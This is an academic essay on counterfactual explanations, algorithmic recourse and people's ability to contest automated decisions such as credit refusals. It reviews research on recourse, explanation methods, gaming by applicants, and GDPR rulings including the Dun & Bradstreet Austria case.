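*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes two philosophical arguments for recourse. The first comes from Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who argued in 2020 that people need recourse to pursue plans over time. Someone who hopes to buy a flat in five years has to make choices now, and those choices make sense only if the institutions she will face are regular, understandable and correctable enough for her to plan around them. If she can see how to avoid a refusal, she can trust that success won't depend on luck, and she can make further plans that depend on having the flat.

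The second argument, by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, uses the capability approach, which focuses on the real options people have to live in ways they value. Recourse adds to these options only if people can act on the recommendations and the recommendations are varied enough to suit people with different amounts of time and money.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument supports predictable rules more than it supports a route to approval for everyone. An applicant who knows that one lender will never approve her can plan around it, and a lender shouldn't lend to people who can't repay merely to give them recourse. The argument for such a route is stronger when the applicant can't go elsewhere, or when the refusal depends on facts that have little to do with repayment. Accurate advice that she can't follow gives her no new options, and the capability approach explains better why that is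 wrong.

### Refused whatever one does

Suppose the applicant can't raise her income or repay any of her debt, and she needs the loan within a year. If she stays at her address, she has 70 points now and will have 80 at the end of the year. If she moves, her score falls to 50. None of these scores reaches the lender's threshold of 100, so she has no recourse, even though she knows the whole rule.

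Without the deadline she would have recourse, because she could wait three years. Whether someone has recourse therefore depends on which changes count as possible. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) uses only limits that apply to everybody. For example, people can't get younger or change their protected characteristics, and an account can't become two years older unless its owner does too. The paper's method lists every combination of features the person could reach within those limits and runs the model on each. If the model refuses them all, that proves the person has no recourse.

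*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) also reports how many refused people could get approved by changing one feature. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features much as the loan formula does.

| Data | People in the data | Refused people with no recourse | Refused people for whom one change is enough | Refused people who need several changes at once |
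|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, from the credit-scoring company FICO | 5,842 | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |

These shares are probably too low for the models studied, because the researchers ignored personal limits and assumed, for example, that anyone could earn more. But the researchers trained their own models on public data, so the shares don't measure how many real applicants have no recourse.

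The share of refused people with no recourse also varies a great deal between models. With a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, it was 28.6 per cent in the German data but only 0.2 per cent in Give Me Some Credit. With XGBoost, another tree-based method, Kothari and colleagues found a share of 22.3 per cent in the home equity data, while the 2024 paper found 53.1 per cent. How the researchers trained each model presumably matters a lot.

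In the 2023 experiments on home equity loans, the random forest left 31.3 per cent of refused people without recourse. A lender could reduce that share by choosing XGBoost, which was about equally accurate. An applicant can't choose which model the lender uses, however well she understands both.

An accurate model can still leave people without recourse. Kothari and colleagues give an example with two features that nobody can undo, having applied before and being at least 60. Of 42 people with both features, 27 failed to repay, so the most accurate model refuses all 42, including the 15 who repaid. Lenders also usually learn only whether approved customers repay, so people who can never get approved can't produce evidence that refusing them was wrong.

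Sometimes a whole group has no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) grouped possible applicants by characteristics they can't change, such as age and gender. For 18.3 per cent of the 715 groups in the Give Me Some Credit data, their model would refuse every possible member, whatever they did. Testing only the people in the training data can give false reassurance. In the home equity data, 91.6 per cent of 155 groups passed such a test, but these included 58 groups (37.4 per cent of the 155) that contained possible applicants with no recourse.

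Lawless and colleagues also examined a published scoring system for predicting reoffending in Pennsylvania, which rates an offender as low-risk if the score is below 5. They let every feature vary except age and gender, so even the criminal record could change. Two groups, one of them men aged 21 to 25, could still never be rated low-risk. The researchers needed only the scoring rules to discover this, so publishing the rules had made the system easier to criticise. But the discovery doesn't help a 22-year-old man get a low-risk rating, because he can't change his age or gender.

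### Explanations that lead nowhere

Some programs recommend changes that nobody could make. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, on the home equity data. With the XGBoost model, DiCE gave impossible recommendations to 42.1 per cent of refused people. It can enforce simple limits on single features, but not every limit that links several features. These mistakes can be hard to spot because about 27 per cent of people were told to change five or more features at once.

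DiCE also found no recommendation for 42.7 per cent of refused people, although about half of them did have recourse. So an applicant who gets no recommendation can't conclude that nothing would help.

A lender may instead send a short list of the features that counted most against an applicant. Cheon and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to make such lists, with up to four features each, and checked whether changing just one of the listed features would lead to approval. For logistic regression on the home equity data, 92.7 per cent of LIME's lists and 77.3 per cent of SHAP's contained no feature that would do so on its own.

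These figures are partly due to the models, because no list could have helped the 59 per cent of refused people who had no recourse or needed several changes at once. But among the remaining people, LIME's lists left out every useful feature for about four in five, and SHAP's did so for more than two in five. Excluding features that nobody can change helped only a little, since 70.3 per cent of SHAP's lists still contained nothing useful.

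A feature can be a major reason for a refusal even when few or no changes to it would lead to approval. In the loan example, the applicant loses 30 points because of her debt, but reducing it leads to approval only if she pays off all of it. Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. If the applicant can reduce her debt in steps of 1,000 euros, only one of the ten possible reductions works, so the score is 0.1. She would still need to be told how much to pay off.

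They would list features only for people who could get approved by changing one of them. For people with no recourse, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or a regulator. This would avoid false hope, but withholding the reasons seems a mistake, because they may help a refused applicant choose another lender.

### Advice that fails when people follow it

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the assumptions behind such advice in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons* (2020). Such advice assumes that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do, that past data can show how changes in different features compare, and that the features matter only to this decision. It also assumes that the model stays the same, that changing a feature further in a helpful direction never hurts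 a person's chances, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

"Earn 15,000 euros more" breaks the first assumption because it describes a result rather than an action. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays this much more but has to borrow 6,000 euros for a car to get there. Her score is then 110 − 48 + 20 = 82, and the lender refuses her. If she could have taken the bus, she would have reached 100.

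Wachter and colleagues had acknowledged that changing one feature may unexpectedly change others. They argued that a search can consider several features together, but that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and to explain to laypeople. Because side effects are often uncertain, *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a change will work. The method draws many possible outcomes at random, including side effects, and runs the model on each. If four in ten of the applicant's possible new jobs require the car, her chance of reaching 100 points is 60 per cent. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a person's chance is below 1 per cent, a tester needs at least 299 random outcomes, all of them refusals. A lender or an auditor could easily run this test, but an applicant usually couldn't.

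An apparent improvement can also count against an applicant. Using XGBoost and a more detailed version of Give Me Some Credit, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun found an applicant who was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to 66 per cent but refuse her if she reduced it to 55 per cent. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100. If only her income changed, it would have to fall by at least 581 for the model to approve her. Fewer than 7 per cent of LIME's and SHAP's lists for this model named a feature that a person could safely change in the direction she would expect. A letter that merely mentioned income would have encouraged the second applicant to earn more, which would not have got her approved.

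Even correct advice can become outdated if the lender raises its threshold while the applicant carries out her plan. If the threshold rises to 130 during the three years she waits, she reaches 80 − 30 + 50 = 100 points and is 30 points short again.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people who have received advice, or promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a certain period. Such a promise would give an applicant control over the decision as well as information about it, because the lender would have to approve her even if it no longer wanted to. But a lender might reasonably refuse to commit for three years, since the economy may worsen and more borrowers may default. A six-month promise would be more realistic. It would help someone who can pay off her debt quickly, but not someone whose only option is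 to wait.

Advice can also change the decision without making the applicant more able to repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as a case where the person accepts that the refusal was correct and changes both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the lender approves the loan and she repays it. Suppose the applicant instead borrows 10,000 euros from her brother to pay off her recorded debt. She reaches 100 points and gets the loan, but she still owes the 10,000 euros in addition to the new loan. The lender has lost useful information, and she may have taken on more debt than she can repay.

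People often call this gaming. It differs from the legitimate use of information that Cofone and Strandburg defend, because the applicant only appears to have become a safer borrower. A decision maker can prevent gaming by using only features that people can't change, which may be sensible for software that detects fake accounts. In lending, though, this would also take away recourse from people who really could improve their finances. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues add that ignoring changeable features may discard useful information.

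Advice can become outdated when many people follow it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 past customers with at least five years at one address repaid their loans. The lender publishes its formula, and another 1,000 people stay where they are to earn points. Staying doesn't make them more likely to repay, and 850 of them repay. The lender then retrains its model on all 2,000 people, of whom 1,800 (90 per cent) repaid. A long stay at one address is now weaker evidence that someone will repay, so the new model might give 7 points a year instead of 10. Our applicant, who has waited until her fifth year, would then get 80 − 30 + 35 = 85 points and be refused again.

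Advice to pay off debt should hold up better, because people with no monthly repayments on an old loan can more easily repay a new one. A lender that wants its advice to last should therefore recommend changes that improve people's ability to repay. It would need to know which features cause that ability to improve, and its data may not show that.

### Choosing which explanation to give

Most refusals have several true counterfactual explanations, and someone has to choose which to give. The lender in the loan example could tell the applicant to earn more, pay off her debt or wait. If it sells a debt consolidation product, it may prefer to talk about debt. If it doubts that it could defend its rule about addresses, it can leave that rule out and give her a true explanation about income instead.

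In *Explanation Hacking* (2025), Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that recourse explanations let decision makers choose an explanation that suits their own purposes, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Their worry is justified even if every explanation is accurate. An applicant who hears only about income doesn't know that waiting would also have worked, and she may take a second job she didn't need.

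Understanding the whole rule would protect an applicant better, but that isn't always possible. If a neural network rejected her application, she can't simply read the complete rule, and useful advice may be better than a general account of how the network works. A reasonable compromise would be to give her several different options and tell her there may be others.

Limiting advice to changes that people can make could also hide the facts they would most want to challenge. If the search for the Black law student's counterfactual had left out race because she can't change it, she would probably have heard only about her exam score, and not that her race had affected the result. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

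They suggest letting people, or auditors acting for them, request counterfactuals directly from an automated service. This would reduce the lender's control over which explanation each person receives but wouldn't remove it, because whoever sets the measure of distance still influences which changes come first. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that a lender would have to learn more about an applicant's life to find out which changes suit her, and collecting that information could itself intrude on the freedom that the advice should support.

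### Measuring whether people can act on an explanation

An explanation is actionable if someone can do something useful with it. The recourse studies measure this by running the model again on changed features, which shows whether a change would alter the decision but not whether a person would try it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) instead asked people what they would do with the information.

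The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for a little over an hour each on average. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a patient's drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Everyone looked at a picture of the system's screen and talked through what they would do. From the transcripts, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Some actions take place in the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The catalogue also includes changes of mind.

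Developers can use the catalogue to state in advance what they expect people to do with each piece of information, then check whether people do it. This is a more demanding test than asking whether an explanation is clear. The evidence is limited, however, because the interviewees described what they would do in an imagined situation, and the picture didn't respond to their actions.

The interviewees were also not decision subjects. A doctor can ignore the recommended dose and prescribe another, while the patient may not even see the screen. An explanation that the doctor can readily act on could therefore be useless to the patient. Similarly, a loan officer may be able to override the score, while a refused applicant may only be able to change her finances.

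Counting changes of mind as actions also makes the measure less suitable for decision subjects. One doctor, asked how they would use information about the model's variables, said it would mainly increase their trust in the system. That may matter to a doctor deciding whether to rely on a recommendation, but a refused applicant could come to trust the lender more and still have 70 points. A better test for applicants would give them different explanations after a refusal, then record who tries to change something, who succeeds, and who is approved on reapplying. It should also record who repays the loan, because an explanation doesn't help people if it gets them a loan they can't afford.

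## Challenging a decision as wrong

Advice on recourse treats a refusal as correct and tells the applicant what she could change about herself. An applicant who believes she would have repaid the loan has no reason to change anything, but she has to give the lender grounds to reverse its decision. Many writers expect explanations to provide those grounds, but recent work suggests that the usual kinds of explanation seldom do.

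### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a careful argument that people need explanations to speak up for themselves in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It concerns institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others, such as a welfare office. In outline, she reasons as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to tell decision makers what they want and value, plan around the rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
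2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, because people who don't know the rules can only guess what to say or do.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other information does.
4. The cost is tolerable, in the sense that nobody affected could reasonably reject a duty to explain.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations, and decision makers owe them whether they want to give them or not.

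To let people challenge a decision, Vredenburgh asks for the rule and the main reasons for applying it, not the code. In one of her examples, the Australian government looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits, using a program that treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly over the year. A fruit picker might earn 26,000 dollars in half a year and then claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The program would assign her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those without work, and she might be asked to repay money. Anyone who reads the rule can see this error, and the fruit picker can prove her case with payslips.

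The third premise is the most doubtful, because evidence of wrongdoing is sometimes enough to challenge a decision without any explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. Nobody had explained the rejections to him, but his friend's remark was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to complain to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory.

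Vredenburgh replies that Kyle probably wouldn't have complained if his father hadn't been a lawyer. Laypeople often can't tell that a feature is objectionable unless they know why the decision maker thinks it relevant. For example, some employers treat a credit score as a sign of trustworthiness. A job applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her doesn't know why it mattered to the employer, so she can't argue that it doesn't show whether she is trustworthy.

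This reply shows that a layperson often needs more than bare evidence, but not that an explanation would be enough, since the other Kyle most obviously lacks a lawyer. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, because she wants experts to help people for free. She also thinks that decision makers can describe a very complex model through a simpler one that approximates it. That is risky for someone contesting a decision. If the lender's summary left out the cap on years at an address, an applicant with seven years at hers would calculate 30 points too many and wrongly accuse the lender of an arithmetic mistake.

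### When a refusal is wrong

An applicant who calls a refusal wrong may mean that she would have repaid, or that the lender misjudged the facts it had. Freiesleben and colleagues separate these complaints by comparing the lender's decision with two standards. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 per cent. Suppose also that among 100 people with exactly the applicant's income, debt and years at her address, 85 would repay.

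| Decision | What settles it | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay | Approve, if she is one of the 85 |
| Epistemically correct | The real chance that people with her true features repay | Refuse, because 85 per cent is too low |
| Actual | The model's estimate, from the features on record | Depends on the model and the record |

"Normatively correct" means that the decision fits the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is good. If the lender refuses all 100 people, each refusal is epistemically correct, but 85 are normatively wrong. An applicant may be right that she would have repaid and still have no way to get the decision reversed, because the lender can't tell her apart from the 15 who would have defaulted.

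Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out moral objections, such as that 90 per cent is too strict or that nobody should lose points for moving house. They hold the lender to its own principles because most disputes never reach a court. A lender that takes its principles seriously should concede when someone shows that it has misapplied them.

They then rank what an applicant might be able to show, from weakest to strongest.

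| Level | What she can show | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some case close to hers | LIME, with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly in some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor, with a sound intuition |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision about her is wrong, given her true features | Equally good models that disagree, or wrong feature values |
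| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether she will repay | Evidence that the model leaves out |

If the record about her is accurate, a wrong decision in her case is also an example of a wrong decision near her case, and every wrong decision involves a wrong estimate. But a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, and a wrong decision near her case doesn't mean that hers was wrong. Explanations can help her show only that an estimate was wrong or that there is a wrong decision near her case.

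### Why explanations point only to errors nearby

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can challenge decisions by combining explanations with their own intuitions. For example, an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have helped her will suspect that something is wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that she may well be right, but prove that this alone doesn't show the lender was wrong to refuse her.

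They illustrate this with a model trained on 800 of the 1,000 records in the German credit data. The model refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Two such similar requests should surely get the same decision, so at least one of these decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval. In that case, the applicant has only shown that the lender would have wrongly approved somebody else, which is no reason to lend to her.

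(The example shows that such conflicts can happen, not how often they do. The researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and they had let the model fit its training data so closely that it was right about only 68 per cent of new cases. Approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.)

LIME's local approximations support an even weaker conclusion. Suppose people's real chance of repaying rises from 60 to 62 per cent when their income rises from 40,000 to 42,000 euros, but the model's estimate falls from 60 to 58 per cent. LIME would show that extra income counts against the applicant, and she would be right to find this absurd. But the lender requires a chance above 90 per cent, so it is right to refuse her at either income, even though the model is wrong about the effect of extra income.

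Anchors, a method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, finds conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the model's decision in similar cases. For the German data, one such rule was that the model refuses people who have certain kinds of current account and want to borrow for more than 31 months. An applicant may think that people with good savings deserve a loan even for that long. If she is right, the model makes mistakes where the two rules overlap, which they did for ten people in the training data.

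The conclusion of Freiesleben and colleagues needs a qualification. If the applicant has good savings, and good savings really are sufficient, then the refusal was wrong in her own case, not only in nearby cases. Their counterexample avoids this by using a person to whom the intuitive rule doesn't apply. But the applicant's argument would rest entirely on the rule about savings, and she could have made it without the Anchor, since she already knew that the lender had refused her. She would also have to persuade the lender that the rule has no exceptions, which is hard because even a very high salary may not be enough for someone with large debts.

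All of this assumes that the applicant's intuitions are sound, and they may not be. A lender can be right to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, although they are nearly the same age. Very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment, so a model that is cautious about them may have learned a real pattern.

How strongly a nearby error supports an applicant's challenge depends on whether she wants the decision reviewed or overturned. Huang and Grote distinguish information that justifies a review from information that justifies overturning the decision. If the lender refused an applicant but would have approved her for a slightly larger loan, she has a reasonable claim to have somebody look at her file. But most models make mistakes somewhere, so if any error near an applicant entitled her to a review, the lender might have to review nearly every refusal.

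### Evidence that supports reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, can justify reversing a decision. None requires the applicant to understand how the model works inside.

One ground for challenging a decision is predictive multiplicity, which means that models with the same overall accuracy disagree about the same person. This can happen because developers make some training choices for good reasons but others by convention or at random, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models, of which 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. If approval is epistemically correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. Unless the lender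 has a good reason to prefer the model it used, she can object that its choice of model was partly luck.

This minimum can mislead someone who already knows that the lender refused her. If 95 of the 100 models would approve her and the lender happened to use one of the other five, she has a very strong case. But the minimum is only 5 per cent, the same as if 95 models had refused her. She should therefore ask how many models approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues sensibly add that the lender should draw the models at random and without using her data, so that it can't assemble a set that agrees with its decision.

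A decision is simpler to challenge when the feature values are wrong. An applicant's file may contain an outdated job, a duplicate debt or a court record belonging to someone with the same name. In the earlier example of a repaid loan, correcting the record brings the applicant's score to 100, and the lender should approve her. The lender can hardly dismiss that score, since it relied on the same model to refuse her.

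But a correction doesn't always change the decision. If she still owes 4,000 euros of the 10,000 on record, her correct score is 80 − 12 + 20 = 88, and the refusal stands. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to see the data held about them and try a limited number of other values in the model. She could then find out whether a mistake changed the decision before she spends weeks proving it.

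The remaining kind is evidence the model never considered. For example, the applicant may have paid her rent on time for eight years, but the lender doesn't record rent. Perhaps 85 per cent of people with her recorded features repay, but 96 per cent of those who also have a rent history like hers do. The refusal was then epistemically correct given the features the lender used, but not when her rent history is included. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with the principle that people should base beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also prove that if models make the best possible use of their data, adding features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

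In practice, the lender has no model that includes rent, so the applicant must argue that her rent history matters and somebody must judge the argument. The proof doesn't cover that person's judgement, which may be poor. Applicants will also choose what to send. Someone who pays her rent on time but gambles will send the rent receipts and leave out the gambling, so the lender still won't have all the evidence. And some people who would repay have nothing to send. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery, and no procedure could identify her in advance.

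Freiesleben and colleagues' account also works best when both sides want the same thing. A lender that makes money from reliable borrowers should be glad to find one. An organisation that saves money by refusing people, or that would have to reopen thousands of other cases, may not want to look for its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who would supply the evidence in that situation and who would settle the dispute.

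### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote go through the ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each one. They require only that the explanation give information good enough to justify a review.

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. For example, a program might reject Kenji for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, or if he were white. The second fact gives him strong grounds for complaint, even if the first describes a smaller change and his race wasn't the main reason for the rejection. An explanation that gives only the main reason could therefore hide the discrimination.

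Somebody therefore has to look for such counterfactuals deliberately, and there may be many. A program might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three features that nobody should use, each with two possible values, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Some cases also require facts that no counterfactual contains. Behm would have had to show that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, and also that his illness caused the low score and had no bearing on the job.

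A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. In another invented case, a hospital's program predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his predicted risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him.

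Yaojun's diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence, and he learns from the counterfactual that it is relevant. Without the counterfactual, he might not have thought to mention his blood disorder. Explanations can therefore be useful even when they can't overturn a decision themselves. However, Yaojun has to know about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia to see the connection, and most patients would need a doctor to point it out.

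Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding clerical errors. The loan applicant whose file still lists a debt she has repaid would discover the mistake if the lender told her that she needed to owe 10,000 euros less, because she would know that she owed nothing. But if the lender picked the nearest change by the measure in the recourse example, it would tell her to earn 15,000 euros more. That explanation would be true of the model but would give her no hint that the record is wrong. Huang and Grote recommend simply asking people to check their records.

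### Letting applicants question the model

Since no single counterfactual suits every complaint, Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their own. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had a better personality test result, and then if he were of a different race. He could base his questions on facts about his life that only he knows.

They would limit the number of questions, because the answers can reveal personal data or allow someone to copy the model. The loan formula could be copied with only a few questions. If the lender returned a score for each one, an applicant could ask about her own case and then change income, debt and years at her address one at a time. Those four answers would give her all three weights, and a fifth, about a very long stay, would reveal any cap on years. Copying a neural network would take many more questions, but a determined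 competitor could get around the limit by using many accounts.

A limit makes it important to ask the right questions, and people may not know what those are. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits better than anyone but can't tell which of them matters until a doctor asks. They therefore want people to choose their questions with help from case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. Like Vredenburgh's free experts, the case workers would supply much of the understanding that laypeople lack. The proposal is plausible but untested, and Huang and Grote leave open what cost would be acceptable. If funds were short, it would make sense to show everyone their records first and keep the case workers for disputes that the records didn't settle.

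Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* raises a more basic objection to counterfactuals. People have to take them on authority, because they learn what to do but can't examine why. In her example, a child protection agency tells parents they could keep their child if they moved house or accepted mental health treatment. Parents would feel they had to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would also suggest that the problem lay with them and not with the agency's system.

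Letting the parents ask more questions would help somewhat, since they could discover that the agency had left out an easier option. They still wouldn't learn why moving house should matter. Pamuk would instead have governments justify whole systems to the public, by standards that citizens settle politically, so that citizens can challenge the system together. That might eventually get a bad rule removed, but a family in the middle of a dispute also needs its own hearing.

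### The dispute over a right to explanation

Some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to explanations. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a useful explanation often has to give reasons, and that automated systems don't have any. For example, a lender's program might refuse someone a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. She may want to know whether this counts because it indicates how responsibly people use credit, or only because people with such histories tend to be rich. The second basis seems less fair. But in Taylor's view, the program has no reasons, so it makes no sense to ask for them.

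Taylor adds that it may be impossible to tell which factors made a difference in a very complex model, and that a right to reasons would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich.

Taylor's point about machines is right, but it doesn't defeat Vredenburgh's proposal, which puts the duty to explain on the people who use them. Someone at the lender decided to use borrowing history and can be asked why. Taylor replies that organisations often keep such reasons secret. Where reasons exist, that is a good argument for making organisations disclose them. Judging outcomes works well for finding unfair treatment of groups, as ProPublica's study of COMPAS did. It helps an individual applicant much less, because a lender can have excellent results overall and still be wrong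 about that applicant. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the purposes explanations were meant for.

According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that laypeople lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions check that systems are safe, as happens with medicines. Their argument seems right about the explanations that even legal experts found hard to follow, but too pessimistic about simple ones. People don't need statistics to recognise a debt they have repaid, and laypeople in the Austrian interviews raised sensible objections to a fairly complicated system. Huang and Grote object that replacing explanations with institutional checks takes away people's ability to act for themselves. But people could have both,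 just as patients rely on regulators to test a medicine and can still tell their doctor that it makes them ill.

Scott Robbins raises a different difficulty: people can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If an applicant learns that she lost points because of where she shops, she can't tell whether that is a mistake unless she has a view on whether lenders may consider it. But she only needs to recognise one clearly unacceptable consideration, not list all the acceptable ones. The law already names some that are unacceptable, such as race. The difficulty is more serious for unfamiliar features, but if the lender had to give its reasons, as Vredenburgh demands, the applicant could at least dispute them.

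Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a right to most kinds of explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to give people what they want from an explanation. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Their rarity is hard to judge, though, because without an explanation these cases would go unnoticed. Rarity also matters less when the harm is serious and easy to prevent. A few serious mistakes could justify showing people their recorded data, which takes little effort, but a duty to explain every neural network in depth would need much stronger support.

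Requiring explanations may also make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that an explanation helps people speak up for themselves only if it is true to how the decision was made and can be independently checked. They think both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way, whether a person or an AI decides. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may call for one in particular cases. Their argument is easier to accept for choosing a novelist to publish than for lending, where the lender knows in advance that it wants borrowers to repay.

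In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends the demand for explanations but applies it to the decision rather than the software. He would avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the output. Opaque systems could still have other roles, even in high-risk decisions, as long as someone can explain the resulting decision. This would apparently rule out Muralidharan and Savulescu's arrangement, in which a person only accepts or rejects a program's recommendations.

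A lender could follow Buijsman's advice by using an opaque model to find missing documents or possible fraud, and having a loan officer make each decision and give the reasons. The applicant could then show the officer her rent receipts, which the model can't take as input. But loan officers also make mistakes and have prejudices, and deciding every application by hand would cost more. The applicant would also still need the officer or a superior to be willing or obliged to change the decision.

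## Legal rights to information and what people achieved with them

If the law gives a loan applicant a right to a review, the lender may have to reconsider a refusal. Legislators usually write this right separately from the right to information about a decision and attach different conditions to each. A lender can therefore explain a refusal as the law requires and still be free to let it stand.

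### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights to information about automated decisions and rights to challenge them. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. For important decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they should expect. Article 22(3) lets them contest such a decision, give their point of view, and have a person at the organisation step in.

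These rights mainly concern decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises such decisions has to provide its own safeguards, so someone dealing with a tax office may have different rights from someone dealing with a bank.

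Suppose the imaginary lender refuses the applicant without any employee looking at her file. She uses Article 15 to find out that her debt counted against her, and Article 22 to make an employee consider her eight years of rent receipts. But Article 22(3) doesn't specify how much the receipts should count against the 30 points she lacks, and the employee may confirm the refusal. She could have demanded the review without asking for an explanation, though she might not have known what to send.

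Credit agencies could once avoid these articles by saying that they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that a score is itself a decision if the bank relies heavily on it. According to *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025), the ruling extended the right to an explanation to certain preparatory decisions.

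### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most important ruling on what people can learn under Article 15(1)(h). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and it argued in court that trade secrets excused it from saying more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h).

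That decision was final, but it didn't get CK an explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already said enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK went to court again, this time against the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should get at least:

- the data about her that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
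- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers. She had good reason to check, because the company had told her that her credit standing was very good, which could hardly explain why she couldn't get a 10-euro contract.

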